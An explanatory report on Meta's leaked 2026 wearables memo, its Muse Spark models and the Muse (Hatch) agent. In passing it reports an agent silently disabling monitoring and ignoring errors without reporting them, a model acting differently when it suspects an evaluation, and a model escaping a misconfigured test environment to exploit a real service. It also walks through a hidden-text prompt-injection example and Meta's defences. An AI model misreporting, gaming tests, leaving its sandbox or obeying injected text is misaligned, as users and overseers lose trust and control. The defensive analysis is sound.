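# Meta's leaked May 2026 wearables memo: the AI pendant, the new glasses and what followed

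## What the memo said and how it became known

On 29 May 2026 the technology news site The Information published an article by Jyoti Mann about an internal memo by Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables. In the memo, Himel set out plans for an AI pendant (a small device, worn on the neck or clothing, that captures sound and perhaps images for an AI assistant), a larger range of AI glasses, and an offering for business customers called Wearables for Work. Meta has not published the memo, so outsiders know of its contents only from Mann's article and other outlets' summaries of that article.

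Most of Mann's text is behind a paywall. According to the free opening, Meta would start testing a pendant "in the next year" as part of a roadmap meant to reverse its hardware division's heavy losses. Reuters published a summary the same day. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, as Abraham reported in *Meta plans AI pendant, 'wearables for work' in hardware boost*. Reuters added that line only in the second update of the story, so earlier versions don't include Meta's response.

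Himel has held several leadership posts in more than 15 years at Meta, according to the page for *Boz to the Future Episode 22*, a company podcast hosted by Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer and head of the hardware division. Himel's memo carries authority as a plan for the glasses and pendants because he is the executive responsible for them. It carries less authority on the AI software the devices would use, since other people at Meta lead that work.

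### Meta's wearables before the memo

Meta's hardware division, Reality Labs, makes headsets, smart glasses and the software for them. It lost about $19 billion in 2025. For years its main project was virtual reality and the "metaverse", Meta's name for shared virtual worlds. Road to VR's *Meta Reportedly Plans 4 New Smart Glasses Models* describes a sharp shift early in 2026, when the division began to prioritize AI and smart glasses over virtual reality.

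AI glasses look much like ordinary glasses, but the frame holds microphones, speakers and usually a camera, and the wearer can talk to an AI assistant. According to The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI pendant*, by the spring of 2026 Meta's glasses could answer spoken questions, translate speech as it happened and identify things in view. Most models had no display and answered by voice, but the Meta Ray-Ban Display shows text and images in the lens and works with a wristband that reads the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles (electromyography, or EMG). Meta's *CES 2026*, a post about the January trade show in Las Vegas, describes a teleprompter for these glasses and a trial with Garmin using the wristband as a control for cars. In the same post, Himel said that people who wear the band regularly want it to control more than their glasses.

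Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. Up to the time of the memo, all the glasses were sold under those two brands. In 2024 the companies extended their agreement to 2030. EssilorLuxottica reported in February 2026 that it had sold more than 7 million pairs with Meta during 2025. Several outlets published that figure alongside the memo's sales target, but it comes from EssilorLuxottica and isn't part of what Himel reportedly wrote.

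The software terms "model" and "agent" appear in every account of the memo. A model is a trained system that takes in words, sounds or images and produces a response. Himel named Meta's model Muse Spark as the basis for the devices. An agent uses a model to carry out a task over several steps. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*, an Associated Press report, that an agent goes beyond a chatbot because it can act on a person's behalf. For example, a chatbot asked about restaurants lists some, while an agent can pick one, check for a free table and book it. The agent in the memo was called Hatch, and Meta had not released it as of May 2026.

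### The plans and targets

Four accounts together give nearly all the detail that circulated outside the paywall. PYMNTS's *Meta Plans AI Pendant as Part of Wider Wearables Effort* has the most on business customers, and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on an AI pendant and more smart glasses* has a timetable for the glasses. The Decoder's *Meta's leaked memo reveals AI pendant, supersensing glasses, and enterprise wearables strategy* and heise's *Meta is developing an AI pendant*, the English version of an article from a German technology site, are the best on the pendant and the software. The Decoder sorts the plan into three "pillars", which are the first three rows below.

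| Part of the plan | What Himel reportedly set out |
|---|---|
| AI pendant | Internal testing from spring 2027; possibly a camera; no specifications |
| AI glasses | Up to four new models by the end of 2026; two further models in testing; brands and styles beyond the existing Ray-Ban and Oakley lines |
| Wearables for Work | Pilots with at least 10 companies; at least two large organisations with more than 100 seats or devices each |
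| Software | Muse Spark and later Meta models; the Hatch agent; income from paid subscriptions |
| Sales target | 10 million wearable devices in the second half of 2026 |
| User target | 6.8 million monthly active users of wearables by the end of 2026 |

According to the accounts, Meta planned to reach the sales target with new products and by selling in more countries. The accounts give no deadline for the targets for business customers.

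### How good the evidence is

All of these accounts rest on Mann's article. Reuters, Engadget, heise and The Decoder all give the figure of 10 million devices, which shows that Mann wrote it but does not independently confirm that it was in the memo, because none of the four reports having seen the memo. Daring Fireball's *Meta Reportedly Has a Slew of New Smart Glasses Planned* (2026) mostly quotes Gizmodo's summary of Mann's article, so its readers are three steps removed from Himel. A detail that several accounts share was very probably in Mann's article, while one that appears in a single account may have come from somewhere else.

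There are fair reasons to think the memo is genuine and Mann's reading of it is sound. Mann, who covers Meta for The Information, reviewed the document itself, which is a stronger basis than the "people familiar with the efforts" she cited when she first reported on Hatch on 5 May. She has also reported on another internal Meta memo, about the company's plans to sell AI to businesses. On 24 August, again citing internal documents, she wrote that Meta would launch its consumer agent as soon as the next several weeks, and Meta released one, called Muse, in September. Meta's refusal to comment on the memo is weak evidence either way, since companies often decline to discuss leaked plans whether or not the leak is accurate.

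Himel had publicly described the memo's central commercial idea before the leak. He told The Information's video programme that Meta hoped to make money from its augmented reality glasses (glasses that lay images over the wearer's view) through software features such as AI subscriptions, as Pasricha reported in *Meta's Wearables VP Alex Himel Discusses New Display Glasses*. Mann's article is the only source for the memo's dates, device list and numerical targets.

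These accounts quote very little of what Himel wrote. PYMNTS quotes one full sentence, in which he said that "to build a sustainable business beyond hardware margins" Meta needed to "monetize the software experiences that differentiate our devices". It also quotes the phrase "vertical-specific capabilities", meaning functions built for one industry. Molla's *Meta thinks it can save its hardware division with AI subscriptions* quotes parts of both in the same words, so the English wording is fairly secure. Heise also puts its version in quotation marks, but there Himel speaks of software "services" and of setting Meta's devices apart "from the competition". Those words come from the article's translation from English into German and back, so they can't be treated as direct quotations from Himel.

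All the rest is paraphrase, and paraphrase shifts the meaning in small ways that matter:

- PYMNTS has Himel writing that commercial customers have already proved willing to pay for specialised devices. In The Decoder they are customers who would be more willing to pay, which turns an observation into a forecast. Molla adds that they would pay premium rates.
- In PYMNTS the aim is to "secure pilot programs" with 10 companies. Engadget writes of getting 10 companies to sign up, and a company can run a pilot without ever becoming a regular customer.
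- Engadget has Meta releasing "up to four" new glasses in 2026. Road to VR uses the same words in its first sentence and then, a few paragraphs later, writes "at least four".
- Molla starts Himel's sentence about hardware margins in his words and finishes it in her own, with a push towards paid subscriptions. Himel's sentence ends with software experiences in general. Subscriptions do belong to the reported strategy, but PYMNTS lists them alongside greater use of Meta's AI models and of Hatch.

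In each of these cases, the narrower wording is safer to rely on, at least where the matter cannot be settled from the paywalled text.

The reported dates for testing the pendant differ but are compatible. Reuters, following The Information's opening sentence, says testing will start "in the next year". Heise puts internal tests "in the coming spring", and The Decoder names spring 2027, which falls within a year of 29 May 2026. The Next Web and Road to VR both say testing will begin "next year", which also fits if they mean the calendar year.

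Both heise and The Decoder describe the testing as internal, which means that a company's own staff use an unfinished product and report what goes wrong, a practice known in the industry as "dogfooding". Such a test doesn't imply that the design is finished or that the company has decided to sell the product. The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Is Building an AI Pendant That Listens to Your Day* gives a potential launch "targeted for 2027", but none of the fuller accounts contains a launch date for the pendant, so the claim is best left aside.

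Meta bought Limitless, a start-up that sold a recording pendant, in 2025, and several writers filled the gaps in the memo with what the Limitless device could do. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Creating a New AI Wearable* lists recording speech and summarizing and searching past conversations as capabilities of Meta's product. This is a reasonable guess, but according to heise, the memo gave no details of the pendant's functions, equipment or design beyond a possible camera. Schoon's *Meta reportedly has several new smart glasses in the works* calls the pendant audio-only. Two other accounts say it may have a camera, and they outweigh Schoon's, which rules one out without giving a reason.

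The description of glasses whose cameras stay on for long periods seems to come largely from outside the memo. Mann's article included a prototype labelled "SSG", for supersensing glasses. Gizmodo's *Meta Has a Ridiculous Amount of Smart Glasses Planned for This Year* attributes the description of always-on cameras to earlier reporting by The Information, and heise also cites that reporting when it suggests that the glasses might support a limited form of facial recognition. The Decoder doesn't separate the memo from the earlier reporting, so a reader could easily attribute the whole description to Himel. The suggestion that another prototype, Artemis, is probably Meta's first commercial pair of augmented reality glasses is heise's own. The Next Web likewise suggests that Wearables for Work could include meeting transcription and links to customer databases, but no other account attributes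 those features to the memo.

The Next Web's summary is less careful, stating that the leaked memo "confirms" an AI pendant. Mann's article gave good reason to believe that a Meta vice president had planned one, but only Meta could confirm it, and Engadget and Road to VR both reported that the company had not yet done so.

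## Muse Spark, the model behind the devices

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, less than two months before the memo leaked. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta created in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) put the cost of staffing and equipping the unit in the billions of dollars. Meta's earlier Llama models had fallen well behind those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replacing Llama 4 On Its Smart Glasses*.

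Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), describes Muse Spark as a "natively multimodal reasoning model". A multimodal model accepts several kinds of input, in this case text, images, video and audio, according to *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), a news item from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland. "Natively" means that Meta built the model to handle images from the start rather than joining a separate vision system to a finished language model. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Muse Spark can also use tools, such as web search.

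How much Muse Spark reasons depends on the mode. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Instant mode is the default for chat in Meta AI, the company's assistant, while in Thinking mode the model spends longer on a question. In a third mode, Contemplating, several agents work on a hard problem in parallel. This uses more computing power, but Meta found that it took about as long as using a single agent.

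Meta also trained Muse Spark to keep its reasoning short. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and earns rewards, Meta rewarded correct answers and penalised thinking time. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then pushed it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens (the word fragments a model processes). After that, its solutions grew longer again and its scores rose further. Short reasoning is especially useful on glasses, where the wearer is waiting for a spoken reply.

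At launch, Meta kept the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that this was a change of strategy, since Meta had published the weights of its Llama models. In October Meta partly reversed the change by publishing the weights of a version called Muse Spark Open, under a licence with limited commercial terms. This version has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It is too large to run inside a pair of glasses, but two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

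### From a question to an answer

Suppose a wearer looks at a houseplant and says, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) describes what happens to the audio, and a Meta help page describes what happens to the picture. Together they cover most of the process but leave some steps unexplained.

| Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Detect the wake phrase "Hey Meta" | Glasses |
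| Record the question | Glasses |
| Turn the speech into text | Not stated |
| Decide whether the question needs a photo | Not stated |
| Take the photo | Glasses |
| Pass the data to the internet | Probably the phone; the help page doesn't mention this step |
| Work out the answer | Meta's servers |
| Turn the answer into speech | Not stated |
| Play the answer | Glasses |

Other systems suggest how the open steps could work. *JOVE ICE* (2026) describes AI glasses that share the work with a paired phone and a server. The glasses recognise a few frequent commands. For anything else, the system compares a transcript of the speech with a list of templates and, if one matches, sends the command back to the glasses over Bluetooth. Only requests with a complex or implicit meaning go to the large model in the cloud. A small classifier also estimates from the transcript whether the question needs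 an image, and the camera takes one only if the probability is high enough. UploadVR reported that wearers of Meta's glasses no longer have to say "look and" before a question about something in view, so those glasses must make a similar choice.

Meta's privacy notice mentions text transcripts, which suggests separate steps for recognising speech, answering and speaking. *VisionClaw* (2026) instead connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a Google model that takes in raw sound and produces speech directly. This cuts the delay and keeps the speaker's tone of voice, which a transcript loses.

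The answer has to come from the cloud. Large multimodal models need more computing power than the processors in today's wearables can supply, according to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, likewise warns buyers that none of the AI features on Meta's glasses work locally. A company can therefore improve old glasses by changing the model on its servers. Meta did this in May, when it announced Muse Spark for its first- and second-generation AI glasses, according to Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1*. The Meta Ray-Ban Display had to wait, and UploadVR suggested this was because its assistant also has to compose a visual answer for the lens. Meta later brought Muse Spark to the Display too, starting with users in the United States.

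Sending each question to the cloud requires a working connection and affects the battery and the delay. The wearer waits while the photo uploads, the model processes it and the reply returns, and neither of Meta's pages gives a typical time. Meta called the first Muse Spark "small and fast by design", which should shorten the processing time. Meta also says that Muse Spark matches the older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training compute, but this doesn't mean that answers arrive ten times faster.

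Answering a single question takes only enough power for one photo and a short transmission, but continuous use takes far more. The VisionClaw system received 24 frames a second from the glasses' camera, passed on only about one a second and compressed each one heavily. Even so, its designers added a sound-only mode for long outings to save the battery and cope with unstable networks. The glasses that Meta launched in June run for eight hours on a charge, according to *Meta ships first smart glasses powered by its Superintelligence Labs' Muse Spark* (Dotson, 2026). Glasses that keep their camera running all day would have to work within a similar limit.

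### How capable the model was at launch

Meta's headline result for Muse Spark was 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. The model also scored 38% on FrontierScience Research, which tests research-style problems in science. Both scores come from Contemplating mode, which uses several agents, so they are a poor guide to how well the model answers quick spoken questions.

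SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, is closer to what people ask their glasses. Muse Spark scored 70.8 on it in Thinking mode, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.0 but well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (51.0) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (47.8). But a listener can't rely on a confident answer being correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between Muse Spark's confidence and its accuracy averaged about 50 percentage points, by a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps. All four models did badly, with gaps of 45 to 51 points.

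UploadVR reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on an index that combines many tests, compiled by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, against 57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60 for GPT-5.5 and 61 for Claude Opus 4.8. The model did best on health questions and images and worst on coding and agent tasks, a weakness that Meta acknowledged at launch. The weakness in agent tasks mattered for Himel's plan, which relied on an agent as well as on a model that could identify plants.

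### Meta's models by December 2026

Meta worked on that weakness for the rest of the year. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, from July, reports large gains in coding, tool use and computer use. The new version still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard, according to Fortune (2026). Version 1.2 followed, and then version 1.3 on 2 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes version 1.3 as better at agent and coding tasks and easier to use.

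Meta released Muse Spark's successor, Muse Wonder, on 12 October, together with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results for agents, memory and coding. Both models build on larger base models than Muse Spark does. To measure the benefit of the larger base, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the others. This would help an assistant on glasses, since nobody can predict what a wearer will look at and ask about.

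Meta released Muse Wonder first to software developers and said paying users of the Muse agent would get it next. Meta's announcement about the Ray-Ban Display glasses refers only to "our Muse Spark models", without a version number.

Meta also released smaller models. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), from 9 November, describes Muse Ember, a model for the routine steps that agents repeat all day. It matched the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, on the Artificial Analysis index at about a third of the cost per task. On a test of fine visual detail, Ember scored 80.6, against 78.6 for Haiku and 62.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but Haiku was clearly better on FrontierCode, a test of software engineering. Muse Glimmer is for agents that run on the user's own computer, and NVIDIA lists it under the permissive Apache licence. Low cost matters for wearables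 because every question uses Meta's servers, and a device that sends pictures all day would use them constantly.

### Safety evaluations

Meta tested Muse Spark under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The testers ran the model on its own, the finished Meta AI product with its filters and instructions, and a "helpful-only" version without safety training, which gave an upper limit on what the model could do.

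Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" because it couldn't rule out that the model would give substantial help to an attacker. It then added refusals and monitoring and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower", the level its policy requires for release. Meta gave the other two risks the same rating. For cybersecurity, this was mainly because the model had limited skill. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking exercises in the CyBench test, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%.

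Meta's results on behaviour were mixed. In the table, higher is better in the first two rows and lower is better in the rest.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Stays honest under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| Obeys instructions planted by an attacker (AgentDojo) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
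| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Takes harmful actions in staged scenarios (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 0% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Reveals personal details in the wrong setting (CIMemories) | 78.3% | 5.1% | 82.9% | 24.9% |

Muse Spark was strong at refusing dangerous requests but did poorly in the tests where it acted as an agent. Meta described its tests of attacks on agents as a future baseline, because Meta AI could not yet use outside tools that a user had connected. The memo's plan included an agent that would use such tools, so these results are among the most important for the wearables.

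The AgentDojo test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. A camera gives attackers another route, because they can put instructions on a poster or a menu. Meta's glasses already act on text in view when a wearer asks them to call a printed phone number or scan a QR code. AgentDojo doesn't cover attacks through a camera, so the 11.7% is a reason for concern, not an estimate of how often they would work on glasses.

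The CIMemories score is also relevant to wearables because an assistant that listens and watches for much of the day would have many more personal details to leak. The score counts a detail as leaked if the model reveals it in even one unsuitable setting.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, carried out the main outside evaluation. It found that a near-final version of Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model often called a scenario an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results are a weaker guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. Meta then investigated and found signs that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. In Meta's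 own tests, the model said it suspected a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. It may have recognised the public tests from its training data, which would make the internal results more trustworthy.

Later versions needed new assessments. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gives Contemplating mode the same risk ratings as the basic model. In its report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) again found "high" risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. In August, during a cybersecurity evaluation, one of Meta's models reportedly reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and exploited a flaw in a real outside service, according to AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*. The April report left out the possibility that someone might retrain the model for harmful purposes, because nobody outside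 Meta had the weights then. That reasoning doesn't hold for Muse Spark Open, so Meta gave it extra safety training.

### From test questions to a day of use

Meta ran the biology refusal test on the finished Meta AI product, but most of the other scores in the table come from Muse Spark on its own, in Thinking mode and allowed to reason at length. A quick spoken reply may involve less reasoning, which can change the model's behaviour. In Meta's test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the rate fell from 62.9% to 57.7% when the model reasoned for longer. Answers on the glasses could therefore be somewhat more sycophantic than the best test results suggest.

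Pictures from glasses are also harder for models than most test images. The wearer doesn't frame the shot, and the model has to work out which object the question is about before it can look anything up. *SUPERGLASSES* (2026), published in February before Muse Spark came out, tested 26 models on images taken entirely with smart glasses and found large gaps in performance. *CRAG-MM* (2025), a similar test, contains about 6,200 first-person images, many of them from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, with a target of 15% being dark, blurred, rotated, cut off or partly blocked. A high score on tests like these would be better evidence of how well a model works on the glasses than a high score on Humanity's Last Exam.

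Before Muse Spark arrived, a reviewer who had used Meta's glasses at length found that they were wrong about as often as they were right, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Upgrading One of the Worst Parts of Its Smart Glasses*. The new model may make up answers when the camera fails. In one of Meta's own tests, which asked about scientific charts but left out the image, Muse Spark made up an answer 35% of the time. That was the lowest rate among the models compared, but it is still high for someone who can't see which photo the glasses sent.

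With constant use, wearers would also encounter rare errors often. At VisionClaw's rate of one picture a second, glasses would send 28,800 pictures in an eight-hour day. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 pictures would hardly show up in a benchmark of a few thousand questions, but a wearer would encounter it about three times a day.

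## Hatch and the Muse agent

Himel's memo relied on Hatch, an agent that Meta had not yet shown to the public. Most of what outsiders knew about it came from an article Mann had published in The Information on 5 May 2026, about three weeks before her report on the memo. Citing people familiar with the work, she wrote that Meta was training a consumer agent inspired by a program called OpenClaw and wanted to start testing it internally by the end of June. Meta had built imitations of DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook to test the agent without using the real sites. Mann added that the name might change at launch.

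OpenClaw is open-source software that lets an AI model operate a person's computer in response to messages from a chat app such as WhatsApp. It became very popular early in 2026, but Gizmodo pointed out that it had deleted the entire inbox of one of Meta's own safety leaders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called OpenClaw "exciting" but too complicated for most people to set up, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor*. Engadget also relayed reports that Meta was testing its agents with Anthropic's models instead of its own and hoped to launch the agents towards the end of the year.

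Hatch was probably further along than these reports implied. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta's staff had been using the agent since early 2026, so some of Himel's colleagues were very likely using it already when he wrote his memo. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the company had delayed a release in April to make the product more secure. The end-of-June goal may therefore have been for a wider test. Meta did open Hatch to employees outside its AI lab in July, according to an internal memo that Business Insider obtained and Shopifreaks' *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (2026) summarised.

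### From Hatch to Muse

The Muse agent, which Meta released on 8 September 2026, is the same product as Hatch. In a post that Meta published that day, Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described Hatch in a footnote as "our internal name for Muse in the codebase". Parts of the software kept the old name, including a safety service called "hatch-safety". Paul also reported that Muse was "known internally as Hatch". Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks* reported that staff documents had treated Hatch as a working name.

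Another code name appeared two weeks after the launch. Siddiqui (2026), in *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant*, described a leaked setup screen with the question "Enable Impacc as your glasses assistant?" and suggested that Impacc was Meta's internal name for Muse. This is an inference from one screen, and Impacc could instead be a placeholder or a name for the glasses version alone. Muse could still be Hatch in any of these cases, and Meta's footnote is much stronger evidence than the screen.

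At launch, Muse was available only to adults in the United States. Meta had considered charging up to $199.99 a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026), but it released a free version with paid plans at $20 and $100. The agent runs on Muse Spark, as Himel had planned in the memo, whatever models Meta used in early tests.

### How the agent works

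A user gives Muse a task by messaging it in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp. The task can be a single errand, such as booking a trip, or a long-term goal that Muse turns into a plan. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) mentions selling a car, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. Users can choose how proactive the agent is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

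Each user gets a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a complete computer, running in Meta's cloud. It has its own browser, storage and command line, so Muse can fill in forms, save files and write small programs. The Muse Spark model itself runs outside this machine. In outline, an agent of this kind works in a loop:

1. The software on the virtual machine sends the model the user's request, together with any material it needs, such as the text of a web page.
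2. The model returns the next action, such as clicking a button or running a program.
3. The software carries out the action and sends the result back to the model.
4. The loop repeats until the task is finished or Muse needs something from the user.

For larger tasks, Muse can start "subagents" that work on separate parts at the same time.

**Accounts and services.** Muse reaches a user's accounts mainly through connectors, links Meta built with the companies that run each service. Paul lists the main categories as email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and the smart home. Instagram and Facebook also have connectors. If a service has no connector but offers an interface for other programs, Muse can write its own connector. It can also use ordinary websites through the browser.

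Users choose which services to connect and can disconnect them at any time. Fast Company Middle East explains that email has separate levels of access, so users can let Muse read messages but not send them. Passwords and card numbers go into secure storage outside the part of the machine where Muse works. Muse can use them to log in or pay, but the model never receives them.

**Memory.** Muse stores details from past conversations and uses them without being asked. In one of Meta's examples, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to the user's dinner party. Users can tell it to forget particular things. Muse Spark's poor result on the CIMemories test is a particular concern because an agent that writes to other people on a user's behalf has many chances to reveal what it remembers.

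The virtual machine keeps running after the user closes the app. Muse can schedule repeating jobs, such as checking a web page every hour, and message the user when something changes.

**Approvals.** A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine, and Muse cannot override it. Sentinel must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user for permission when necessary. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions", such as sending an email or making a purchase. The launch announcement doesn't mention social media posts, although a public post can be as hard to take back as an email. Paul writes a little more cautiously that Sentinel prompts Muse to seek authorisation "in certain cases". Users can view a full record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

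### An example: buying a flight

Suppose a user asks Muse to watch nonstop return flights from Boston to Lisbon in May and to buy a ticket if the price falls below $600. The table applies Meta's description of the agent to this task. Meta names only purchases and emails as needing approval, but Sentinel might also prompt the user at other steps.

| Step | User's approval | How an error could cost money |
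|---|---|---|
| The user describes the trip | None | A vague request leads to the wrong dates or a fare without baggage |
| The user connects a calendar, email and a payment service | Needed for each service | Unnecessary access makes a later mistake or attack more expensive |
| Muse checks the fare in the background | None named by Meta | The checks stop and the user misses the low price |
| Muse finds a fare of $580 and fills in the booking form | None named by Meta | Muse overlooks a fee, picks the wrong day or misspells a name |
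| Muse asks whether to buy the ticket | **Needed** | The user approves without reading, or the fare rises before the user replies |
| Muse pays | Covered by the previous approval | Muse pays the wrong amount or pays twice |
| Muse emails the itinerary to a friend | **Needed** | The email goes to the wrong person, which is mainly a privacy problem |

The background checks are a known weak point. Shortly before the launch, a Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. According to internal posts that Paul saw, Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them and sometimes switched off the monitoring "for no apparent reason". A user in that position would assume that the fare had never dropped. An approval step can't catch this failure, because Muse never reaches that step.

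The payment step has better protection. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and Muse pays them with the user's saved payment method. For other businesses, Stripe says, Link issues a single-use virtual card limited to the approved purchase, so a dishonest or faulty website couldn't charge the card again. But the card doesn't help if the user has approved a ticket for the wrong day.

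Link's purchase protections may not help either. They cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. This list seems meant for goods, and Meta didn't say in its announcement whether airline tickets are eligible.

Approval therefore matters most in the middle of the process, when the user can still compare the full price, date, airports and passenger name with the original request. But a fare that drops at three in the morning may be gone by the time the user wakes up to approve it. Letting Muse buy without asking would avoid that delay, but the user could no longer catch mistakes from earlier steps before payment.

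### Reception

Muse reached first place on Apple's US App Store on 18 September, ahead of ChatGPT, and was still there a week later, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that collects figures from several news outlets and research firms. The research company Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days. In their own first 13 days, ChatGPT's app had 3.1 million downloads, Claude's 400,000 and Grok's 200,000.

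These download counts don't show how many people kept using the agent, and they leave out people who used Muse only through WhatsApp or the web. Few early users seem to have paid. The research firm Appfigures estimated that Muse earned about $27,000 in its first 11 days, after app-store fees.

In his keynote at Connect, Meta's annual conference, on 23 September, Zuckerberg said that the company expected to profit from Muse over time "by taking a small fee from transactions" (quoted in Reece, *Muse's mission*, 2026). Muse carries no advertising, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Access to shops therefore matters to Meta's business as well as to users, since Meta can't take a fee on a purchase that a shop blocks.

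At Connect, Meta announced partnerships with Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora, Wayfair and other retailers, according to *Meta debuts "Muse Charm," bringing viral assistant to keychain* (Fried, 2026). It also gave Muse live video chat, spoken conversation and an email address for each user's agent, and said the agent would come to its AI glasses "in the coming months".

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse, and when Meta declined, Amazon blocked the assistant on 20 September. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. People who tried to shop there with Muse received an automatic message about unauthorised access, according to Kitson (2026) in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that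 Amazon also planned to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

The flaws that researchers found in Muse over the following weeks suggest that Amazon's security concerns were reasonable, but Amazon also had a commercial reason to keep agents out. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the customer relationship. A person who shops through Muse may never see Amazon's recommendations or advertisements, and Muse could compare Amazon's and Walmart's prices before the customer looks at either site. Investors saw a similar threat to other companies, and Fried reported a sell-off in shares driven by fears that customers would become less loyal to particular brands.

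The block removed one of the most obvious uses of an agent on the wearables. If someone looked at a pair of shoes and asked Muse to find them cheaper, the answer would leave out Amazon.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads. It works because a language model receives everything, including the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page, as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably separates the instructions from the material the model is only supposed to read. Meta distinguishes prompt injection from "jailbreaking", which aims to override a model's built-in safety features. In a prompt injection, the user may not know that an attack is taking place.

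In the flight example, Muse might open a travel blog that lists cheap fares. The page could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to copy the user's recent emails into a form on the same site. A human reader would not see the instruction, but a model that reads the page's text would, and it might treat the instruction as part of its task. An attacker could put the same text in an email, a calendar invitation or a product review. The new email addresses for agents add another route, since anyone who learns an agent's address could write to it.

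Such an attack on an ordinary chatbot usually produces a bad answer. An agent can do more harm because it has access to private information and can send messages or spend money. *Meta SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), notes that prompt injection has been ranked the top security threat to applications built on language models.

One defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside material. Chen and colleagues built an open-source model with this protection and reported that such defences can be very effective. They don't always work. Muse Spark did poorly on the AgentDojo test in Meta's April report, but Meta later trained the model behind the agent to recognise prompt injection, so the version users received in September may have been better at resisting it.

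Meta also designed Muse on the assumption that some attacks would succeed. As Sheasha explains, the agent works inside a sealed section of the virtual machine, while the passwords, Sentinel and other security services are outside it. An injected instruction to reveal a password should fail because the model doesn't have the password. Separate models also check Muse Spark's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack.

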